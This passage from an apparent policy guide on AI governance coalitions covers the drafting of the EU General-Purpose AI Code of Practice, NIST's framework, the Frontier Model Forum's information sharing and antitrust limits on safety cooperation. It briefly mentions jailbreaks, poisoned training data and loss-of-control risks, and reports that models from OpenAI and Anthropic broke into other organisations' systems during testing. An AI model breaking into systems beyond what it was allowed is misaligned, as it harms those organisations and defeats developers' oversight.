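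The group concluded that the initiatives had failed as a way to hold companies accountable or protect people from abuse, though they were useful for learning and building trust. Nearly all had civil society representatives on their main decision-making body. Of those that published the body's membership, only 13% included the people their standards were meant to protect, and none gave them a majority. MSI Integrity's *Influence* adds that almost a third had no procedure through which these people could complain. Of the 20 oldest initiatives, only five had directly measured their effect on these people in the previous five years.

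The missing measurements make the initiatives' claims of success hard to believe, but don't prove that the initiatives failed. MSI Integrity did not compare similar industries with and without an initiative, so it cannot say how much worse conditions might have been without one. It also judged the initiatives by whether they protected rights and compensated victims, which is a demanding test for a voluntary body. A reply to the study, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*, defends four initiatives. It concedes that all four have "fallen well short of perfect consistency" but argues that they have well-developed ways of holding members to account.

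The figures on representation can be applied to AI more safely than the verdict can. A professional advocate in Washington may know little about the work of people in Nairobi who label disturbing images for AI companies. A convener who wants those workers' knowledge has to invite them or a union they chose.

MSI Integrity prefers schemes that workers design and can legally enforce. Tomato pickers in Florida created the Fair Food Program, in which buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart sign binding agreements to buy only from farms that follow a code of conduct. Employers could sign similar agreements covering the AI systems they use to monitor staff. The pickers campaigned for years to win over the buyers, so a convener should not expect workers to get such terms just by asking.

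### A seat inside or pressure from outside

A civil society group that joins a coalition can correct a bad clause before anyone signs it, and may learn which company objects to what. In return, it lends its name to the result and spends staff time it could have used for campaigning. A group that stays outside can demand a ban without finding wording that a company like Amazon will accept, but companies can ignore it.

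Outside pressure has often worked better when the people applying it could withhold something. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI. Arnstein counted about 15 of the first 75 cities in the federal Model Cities programme where residents had gained a significant share of power. In all but one, the city negotiated after residents made angry demands, rather than on its own initiative. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to police in June 2020, during mass protests over racial justice. The Partnership on AI, to which both companies belonged, had taken no position on the technology.

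Public attention alone has less influence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published a letter asking AI developers to pause training for six months. The developers did not pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

A group can sometimes join a coalition and still campaign publicly. The ACLU campaigned for bans on facial recognition while it belonged to the Partnership on AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another partner, helped to lead the September 2026 letter about the secret federal framework. This works only if the group remains free to criticise and has enough staff to attend meetings as well as campaign. A small group should usually join only if the rules give it either a share in decision-making or information it could not get elsewhere. It should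 also decide beforehand what result within a year would justify staying.

### An alliance across political and religious lines

Groups that stay outside can gain influence by finding unlikely allies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform the best human minds. Its signers included Steve Bannon, a former aide to Trump, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI, also signed, according to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development*. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, also mentions evangelical Christian leaders. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

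The thirty-word demand is for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A preamble acknowledges AI's benefits, then lists dangers including people losing their economic role, freedom or dignity, threats to national security, and human extinction. Signers could therefore agree on the demand without agreeing on which danger was worst. The two conditions also appeal to different people, since one relies on experts and the other gives the public a say even if the experts are satisfied.

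The demand leaves out nearly everything a law or code would need, including how to recognise superintelligence before someone has built it, who would enforce the prohibition, what would happen if one country refused, and how to measure consensus and public support. It also doesn't cover harm from existing AI, on which Bannon and Rice might well disagree. Even its main verb was open to interpretation. One signer called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*.

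These gaps are acceptable in a statement meant to show politicians how broad the concern is, but they would be serious flaws in a text for companies to follow, because an auditor could not check compliance with it. The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over how to measure a model's capability concerns one of the questions the statement left open. A convener who wants to turn such an alliance into a framework should expect to lose some signers each time one of these questions is answered, and would be wise to ask early which of them would still support a definition, an enforcer and a penalty.

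### Terms to ask for

The Philadelphia residents are a useful model for groups that are invited to take part. City officials called a hasty meeting, showed them a federal funding application of more than 400 pages and asked them to endorse it. The residents threatened to protest unless they got a couple of weeks to read it. They then rewrote the section on their role, and the city submitted their version word for word.

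Funding is the first requirement, because without it only organisations with rich donors can take part. The Philadelphia residents' council received more than $20,000 a month, roughly $180,000 in today's money. Its leaders got $7 a meeting, and much of the rest paid for organisers, planners and other technical staff who answered to the council. A group negotiating over AI should likewise ask for the cost of a technical adviser it can choose and dismiss, as well as fees, travel, childcare and translation. The companies can provide the money, but someone else should control it and set the amount in advance, so that nobody can punish critics by cutting their pay.

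Outsiders should see each draft on the same day as the companies. Two weeks may be enough to review a short pledge, but a long code needs more time. The rules should also let outsiders propose their own wording, because a questionnaire limits them to subjects the organisers chose.

Written replies make it harder to ignore what people say. American agencies already have to respond to significant comments when they make regulations. The convener of a voluntary framework can publish a table of the main objections, the changes made in response, and the reasons for rejecting the others. So can the convener of a process like the EU's, where civil society groups commented alongside companies. If 300 comments contain 40 distinct points and each reply takes an hour, one person can write the replies in a week.

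The right to publish dissent matters most to a group without a veto. The agreement should let any participant criticise the final text, require the convener to publish that criticism alongside the text, and forbid anyone to list a participant as a supporter without its consent. A confidentiality clause should cover only named secrets and expire. The Partnership on AI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, according to VentureBeat's 2020 report, so readers could not tell who had agreed with them. A group that cannot get the right to publish dissent should decline the invitation and publish its reasons.

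## Drafting a common text with hundreds of participants

A few executives wrote the White House accord in less than ten days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took almost a year, from a call for participants on July 30, 2024, to publication on July 10, 2025, and more than a thousand people and organisations had a chance to comment on it. Among AI risk frameworks, it is the best-documented example of what a convener gains and loses by consulting widely.

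### Why the EU needed a code

The AI Act only outlines the duties of model providers, the companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Every provider must document its models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Some models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't specify what a good evaluation looks like or who should carry it out.

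For most products, European standards bodies settle such details. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that this would have taken too long, because the duties were to apply from August 2025 and few people knew how to manage the risks of the most advanced models. Article 56 of the Act therefore provided for a code of practice, due by May 2, 2025, and made the Commission's AI Office responsible for getting it written. Unlike the convener of a purely voluntary pledge, the Commission could write common rules itself if the code failed, so companies could not avoid common rules by refusing to take part.

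The AI Office first planned to draft the code behind closed doors. According to CSIS, it opened the process after public and political pressure.

### Three drafts in four months

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on September 30, 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). By CSIS's count, more than two-thirds of the participants were academics and individual experts, 4% were model providers, and 21% were from other industry.

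The AI Office divided the work among four groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them inside a company. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, chaired the groups and wrote the text. The AI Office required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. In each round, the experts published a draft, discussed it with the groups online and collected written comments. They also met model providers in separate workshops and briefed the member states and the Parliament.

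The chairs' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the number of responses in the first three rounds. The reading times below assume 20 minutes per response.

| Text | Comments due | Responses | Hours to read them | Time until the next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | September 18, 2024 | 427 | 142 | 8 weeks |
| First draft, November 14, 2024 | November 28, 2024 | 354 | 118 | 3 weeks |
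| Second draft, December 19, 2024 | January 15, 2025 | 336 | 112 | 8 weeks |
| Third draft, March 11, 2025 | March 30, 2025 | No separate figure | – | More than 14 weeks |

The chairs missed the May deadline by ten weeks. When the code came out on July 10, companies had 23 days to decide whether to sign before their legal duties began.

In its closing message, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and more than 1,600 responses. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, posted the message as *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

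### What happens to a single comment

The 1,600 responses averaged about 530 for each of the three drafts. At 20 minutes per response, one person would need almost 180 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read that many, not counting the time to reconcile disagreements. The first two drafts each received fewer responses than the average, but the chairs had only three weeks after the first draft, and one person would have needed all of that time just to read the responses to it.

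Thirteen people can share the reading, but reconciling the comments is harder to divide, because a change to one clause affects others. Suppose the chairs met for two full days, or 16 hours, to decide what to change after the first draft. They would have less than three minutes for each of the 354 responses. If they went through the text instead, they would have about 53 minutes for each of the 18 commitments in the third draft. Any sensible group would go through the text, but then a comment mostly adds weight to a theme others have also raised, and an unusual point can easily be lost.

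The chairs acknowledged in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had concentrated on clarifying and adding detail because little time had passed since the first round of feedback. Participants who had asked in November for a different structure were therefore unlikely to get it in the December draft.

The chairs may often not have been the first to read a comment. The AI Office hired outside consultants to help run the process, and people involved told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments. A summary that reduces a four-page comment to "several respondents want stronger safeguards" leaves out the comment's argument.

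A comment is more likely to be adopted if it names the clause, proposes replacement wording and cites the article of the law that supports it, because a busy chair can use it almost unchanged. It also helps to find others who want the same change, but the EU process made this hard. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards. A convener can easily solve this problem by publishing the list.

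### How discrimination left the main list of risks

The list of systemic risks was among the most disputed parts of the code, because it determines what a provider must test for.

| Text | Risks that every signer with a systemic-risk model must assess | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory, if illegal |
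| Second draft | A main list, with a new, weaker list of "additional risks for consideration" | Still mandatory |
| Third draft | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Moved to the weaker list |
| Final code | The same four | Part of a wider set of risks that signers must consider |

The six risks in the first row come from *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The later texts still include automated AI research, which the chairs made part of the loss-of-control risk.

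The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that the first draft was too narrow in limiting the risk to "illegal" discrimination, partly because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to these models. Google and Microsoft wanted to make it optional to consider this risk. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers in which the two rivals asked for this in identical words.

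The third draft gave the companies what they had asked for. A provider had to assess discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model. The chairs said the risks they had moved were serious, but they thought other laws, including the EU's data protection law and Digital Services Act, dealt with them better.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that those laws leave large gaps. For example, the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model providers run neither. CDT also cited research finding that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even though they understood the dialect better. If so, this kind of discrimination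 does come from greater capability.

CDT's practical argument is stronger than its legal one. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so the chairs' test has a basis in the Act. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and the Act's introductory text gives discrimination as an example of a risk, so the chairs could have defended either list. The lobbying papers show what two companies wanted and that they worked together, but they cannot show that the chairs moved the risk because of the lobbying.

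The final text includes a small concession to the critics. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that signers must consider risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society when they identify systemic risks, with particular attention to the four named categories. So a provider has to consider discrimination, but can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

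Outside testing fared better in the drafting than discrimination did. The first draft asked participants who would count as a suitable evaluator, and the third required an independent assessment before release. Technology companies resisted, according to a participant quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory. The requirement survived with two exceptions, which the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes. A signer may skip the outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one that has already passed, or if it has made reasonable efforts and found nobody qualified. Qualified evaluators are in fact scarce, but a company could also make them hard to find by offering low fees and little access. When evaluators take part, they should get access to the model's reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards, which the White House accord does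 not promise.

The chairs also dropped a requirement that companies define risk levels on a "fixed and comparable scale", explaining that it conflicted with each company's freedom under the code to define its levels differently. The change drew less attention than the treatment of discrimination but may matter more, since one company can now accept a risk that another calls "unacceptable". The Seoul commitments had the same weakness.

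### Did model providers have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which draws on interviews with participants and on lobbying papers, describes how differently model providers and other participants took part in the process. Model providers met the chairs in dedicated workshops. Fifteen American companies were on the guest list, nearly half the total. Other participants joined large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Some had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion.

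In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with everyone, but participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled that the organisers told them only minor changes were possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process.

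The group also found that the consultants had commercial ties to model providers. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while already working for the AI Office. A professor of public management told the researchers that such ties were not illegal and not automatically a conflict of interest. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* reported in June 2025 that Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl had taken the matter to the European Ombudswoman.

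The sharpest criticism concerned the months after March 30, when the chairs worked on the final text in private. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit group, alleged that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and shown the latest version only to them. They also argued that officials had begun to measure the code's success by the number of big companies that signed, which let a company win changes by threatening to refuse. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the American government added to the pressure with a letter against the code.

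Google had complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, lawyers at a firm with many technology clients, made the providers' case more fully in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Providers, they wrote, made up only about 4% of participants but were the ones who would have to follow the code. The Act itself distinguishes between providers, whom the AI Office may invite to take part in drafting, and others, who may support the process. The lawyers also argued that a code no provider used would have no practical effect. A civil society representative who was critical of the process agreed, telling Corporate Europe Observatory, "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke."

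These arguments justify separate workshops, but not withholding the minutes or showing the final text to one side only. Only a provider can explain whether a proposed test is feasible on a model still in training, and it may not want to do so in front of competitors' customers. Sharing the minutes and the final text with everyone would have taken the Commission very little effort and would have let others challenge a claim that something was impossible. Padova and Thess, who defend the companies, agreed with the companies' critics that consultants should not have screened comments.

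Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the openness of the process but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier. Participants had to read the long second draft over the Christmas holidays, which was easier for companies with large policy teams than for the many civil society groups that had one or two people for the whole process.

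### Who signed and who refused

A day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI all publicly said they were still studying the text. By August 1, 2025, 26 companies had signed, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signers, including Mistral AI, IBM and Cohere, and one partial signer. Some small firms on an earlier version of the list no longer appear, and the Commission does not explain why.

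| Company | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters | Signed |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed all three chapters | Did not sign |

Meta claimed that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. These objections may be sincere, but they cannot fully explain Meta's refusal to sign, which it announced in February 2025, five months before the final text existed. More concessions in the spring might therefore not have persuaded Meta to sign.

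xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an "overreach", and thought other parts of the code would harm innovation. No Chinese company signed, as TechInformed noted.

Google signed the code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI, and that parts of them might depart from EU copyright law or expose trade secrets. Anthropic, which also signed, said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. The Commission offered all signers, and only signers, a simpler and more predictable way to show that they obeyed the law.

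Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code, which independent experts wrote, but later declined a much shorter and less demanding accord. The legal benefit of signing the code probably explains most of this difference. Their choices are also consistent with a reluctance to sign a competitor's draft.

### The code since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on model providers during the first year they applied. Since August 2, 2026, it can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU has postponed the Act's rules for certain high-risk AI systems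 until December 2027, but not those for general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects a provider either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the office now uses the code to assess even companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta.

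The code's first real test came from the summer's accidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, broke into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more about security, external evaluation and monitoring. In November it also asked how many incidents had happened, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

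Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. One difficulty is probably that the Act regulates models on the EU market, while the break-ins happened during the developers' own tests. The code asks signers to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. That makes it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to argue that testing is outside the AI Office's remit, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act on which it is based.

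No fine has followed so far. A group of organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament has urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties and to build the capacity to check what providers report about themselves.

### How NIST wrote a framework that nobody had to sign

NIST, the American standards agency, consulted widely on its AI Risk Management Framework but did not need any of the participants to sign it. Congress had asked for a voluntary framework in a law that took effect in January 2021. NIST requested information that July, published a concept paper in December and two full drafts in March and August 2022, and held three public workshops. It released the final version on January 26, 2023, after 18 months of work and about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations.

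NIST staff wrote the drafts. Anyone could download a draft and comment on it without registering as a participant. NIST posted the comments on its website, so journalists and rival companies could see what each company had asked for.

NIST did not ask companies to sign its framework, so none could threaten to withhold a signature, a pressure that distorted the last months of the EU process. Organisations also had much less reason to fight over a recommendation they disliked, since they could ignore it. The framework explains how to govern, map, measure and manage risks, but avoids the hardest question by letting each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The EU chairs also left that decision largely to companies, but they had to negotiate over tests, evaluators and conditions for stopping development, and signatories would be accountable to a regulator for meeting those terms.

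The comparison is uneven because NIST had over six months longer, received a quarter as many comments and covered AI in general. But it suggests that a convener should ask for signatures only when they add something, such as a duty that someone will enforce. For general guidance, a good text that legislators and customers can adopt later may work as well. Texas, for example, gave companies that follow NIST's framework a legal defence.

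### Choices for a convener

A company that drafts the text can write quickly and knows what is feasible, but its rivals may distrust the result, as they perhaps did with the White House accord. Independent chairs are slower but more credible to outsiders. They need paid staff to sort comments, because otherwise the job falls to whichever consultant is available. The convener should publish the names of any such consultant's clients before work begins.

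Publishing a draft lets outsiders find errors and makes quiet concessions harder, but it also encourages participants to take public positions that are hard to abandon. A reasonable compromise is to hold some exploratory conversations in private but publish every full draft, including the last one. In the EU process, giving all participants a final week to point out serious errors would have added little to the ten-week delay and would have addressed the most damaging criticism. The boxes in which the chairs explained their changes to the third draft are worth copying, because each took only a paragraph and gave critics like CDT specific reasoning to dispute.

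Consensus among hundreds of participants is practically impossible. If each of 1,000 participants has a 99.9% chance of accepting a clause, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept it is only 37%. For 18 such clauses, it is close to zero. Even among 30 providers who each have a 95% chance of accepting a clause, the chance that all of them accept it is only 21%. Someone therefore has to decide. Chairs who decide without a vote may still give in to whoever can refuse to sign, so the convener should settle in advance what happens if a large company stays out. The Commission had a good fallback because it could impose its own rules, but Nemitz and Oueslati thought it was making too little use of that leverage.

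When 1,000 people meet in one room, they tend to give speeches, but splitting them into separate meetings can make them suspicious of one another. Separate meetings work better if every group gets the same draft on the same day, each group meets the chairs equally early, and everyone can read the minutes of every meeting. A small mixed group can then work on each disputed clause. For the list of risks, that group might have included two providers, two rights groups and a discrimination lawyer, who would either agree on wording or tell the chairs exactly where they disagreed.

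The EU divided its code into three chapters, which won xAI's signature on the safety chapter even though the company rejected the copyright rules. But companies may sign only the easy chapters. A convener can limit this by putting the most important duties in one chapter and offering the main benefit only to those who sign it.

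## Keeping participants over the years

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI with a public letter, but many members leave a coalition without telling anyone. They send junior staff to the meetings, then stop replying to drafts, while their logo stays on the website. A convener who knows why members usually withdraw can often act before they do.

### Cost and fatigue

An organisation might follow five bodies, such as a standards committee, an industry forum and the groups that update three codes. If each takes 150 hours a year of reading, meetings and written comments, the total is 750 hours, just over 40% of a full-time post (about 1,800 hours a year after holidays).

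| Organisation (invented) | Policy staff | Share of their time that 750 hours takes |
|---|---|---|
| Local tenants' group | 1 | 42% |
| National rights group | 5 | 8% |
| Large AI developer | 50 | Under 1% |

An early sign of fatigue is that one person attends everything and sends comments late or not at all. In the EU's code of practice process, written responses fell by 21% between the opening consultation and the second draft. Short deadlines probably explain some of that fall, but they also wear people out.

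Small groups can share the work. If five groups each follow one body and write notes for the other four, each might spend 150 hours following its own body, 20 writing notes and 40 reading the others' notes. That is 210 hours per group, instead of the 750 it would take to follow all five bodies alone, but each group has to trust the others' judgement.

Companies also repeat the same work for different government bodies. A developer whose model breaks into another firm's network may have to report it to California and Illinois under different deadlines, and answer questions from the EU's AI Office and the White House task force. A convener can offer to draft one form that all four accept, which would cost little and give companies a reason to stay in the coalition.

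### Staff turnover

If a fifth of representatives change jobs each year, the chance that six companies all keep the same representative is about 26% over one year (0.8⁶) and under 2% over three. New representatives don't know why a clause is worded the way it is, so they may reopen a settled argument or overlook a promise their predecessor made.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received that much computing power. OpenAI made this promise outside any coalition, but a company's promise to a coalition can also lose its defenders when they leave the company.

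A convener should worry when only one person at a company can explain what the company agreed to. To prevent this, each member can name two representatives and a senior executive responsible for meeting its obligations. The convener's staff should record the reasons for each decision so that a newcomer can catch up in an afternoon.

### Secrecy between rivals and the Frontier Model Forum

Developers learn things about dangerous models that their rivals need to know, but sharing what they learn can reveal trade secrets or embarrassing failures. The Frontier Model Forum is the main attempt to solve this. Its founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, invited other companies to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

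Longterm Wiki's copy of the Forum's membership page lists the entry conditions. A member must publicly acknowledge AI's safety risks, disclose how it evaluates and reduces them, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research and commit money and staff time for at least three years. These terms are stricter than those of many coalitions, though the page has no information on how the Forum checks that members meet them.

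All the members signed an agreement to share information in March 2025, 20 months after the Forum began. Experts and lawyers from the companies had spent about a year deciding what it should cover, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) or poisoned training data;
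- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at hacking, at helping to make biological weapons or at acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had shared material of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum had used it to write guidance on dangerous prompts about cyberattacks and biology. The update says the sharing helped companies make their models safer but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them or whether two companies did most of the sharing.

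Sharing is voluntary, so a member can keep quiet about its worst failure and stay in good standing. The Forum's founding mandate also included sharing with governments and other stakeholders, but the agreement covers only member companies. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers and to build more channels as needed, including to governments. That May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share.

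A convener can spot trouble by counting members' contributions without revealing their contents. Members who share only what is already public, or who report a flaw months after fixing it, don't trust the system. A short list of what every member must report within a fixed time would help more than a long list of optional items. Neutral staff can also remove company names from reports, although there are so few frontier developers that the others may guess who sent one.

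Companies may also hold back for legal reasons. American developers have a strong common interest in stopping Chinese laboratories from copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on another's answers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says they are not working together to stop it, and therefore proposes a narrow change to competition law.

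### What competition law forbids and allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal in themselves, including those to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps it.

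An agreement can be illegal even if its motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

This is roughly how American law applies to a safety coalition. The details of an agreement can change how it applies, so a convener needs a competition lawyer from the first draft.

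| What rivals want to do | Legal risk | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a jailbreak or an attack | Usually low | Share technical facts and leave out prices, customers and release plans |
| Ask the government together for a law | Very low | Keep side deals out of the lobbying |
| Fund joint research or write a common test | Low to moderate | Let others use the test, and register the project under a 1984 law that limits damages |
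| Refuse to recognise or work with a company that fails the standard | Moderate to high | Use published criteria, an independent decision-maker and a right of appeal |
| Agree to delay models or limit their capabilities | High | Ask a government to impose the limit by law |
| Fix prices or divide up customers | Illegal | None |

A company such as OpenAI can decide on its own not to train a model it thinks too dangerous, but it takes a legal risk if it makes that decision conditional on a competitor such as Anthropic doing the same. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competition law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. The capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November would raise the same problem.

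Four consumers filed a class action in California on September 18, 2026, eleven days before the White House accord, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which includes xAI, agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They also allege that this harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

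The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers, who do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. This may discourage other executives from asking in public whether a plan is legal.

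The consumers want treble damages, which are three times the loss they can prove. Suppose that for six months, 20 million subscribers each received a service worth $1 a month less than it should have been. Their loss would be $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million. The consumers would first have to prove that the companies had agreed to slow down, rather than each deciding to do so alone.

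The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline suggests that the administration suspects them of seeking protection from competitors. The FTC chairman doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking permission to limit development together (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

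The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause among today's leaders could protect their position as well as the public. But a narrow exemption for warnings about dangerous models would not protect their position. Writing in Lawfare, Felstead argues that even the possibility of an investigation can deter cautious companies, and suggests modelling the exemption on the one that already existed for sharing information about cyberattacks.

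Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but would have welcomed guidance from the agencies. One mentioned "a long history" of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

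A review letter would suit a scheme like the Forum's, which shares technical warnings. It would offer less protection to companies planning a joint slowdown, because it states only what the Justice Department intends to do and does not stop customers from suing. The companies would face much less legal risk if a law required the slowdown.

Companies have had no general guidance on collaboration between competitors since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines in the last weeks of Biden's presidency. The agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 and extended the deadline from April 24 to May 21 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI in November.

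### A change of government

A new government can also drop the subject that brought members in, as happened with fairness at the US AI Safety Institute. Governments may change their aims without an election. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain's government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment. The early signs of these changes are usually small, such as a post left unfilled or a familiar word missing from a renewed agreement.

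A convener can protect the work by choosing core projects that officials of different political parties want, such as testing models for hacking skills. More contested work, such as research on fairness, can have a separate budget so that one official cannot end both. Contracts with public bodies should also state who keeps the data and test methods if the government withdraws.

### Members on paper

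Some companies stay in a coalition for its reputation and do little else. Several companies that signed the Seoul pledge, for example, missed its deadline for publishing a safety framework but remained on the list of signers.

Attendance is an early sign of whether a member is engaged, but finished duties are a better measure, because a company can send someone to every meeting and still do nothing. The coalition might automatically move any member that misses two deadlines to a public list of inactive members, without a vote. Colleagues often hesitate to accuse one another, and an automatic rule means they don't have to.

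### What happened in the chemical industry

The best data on members that join in name only comes from Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies started after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous.

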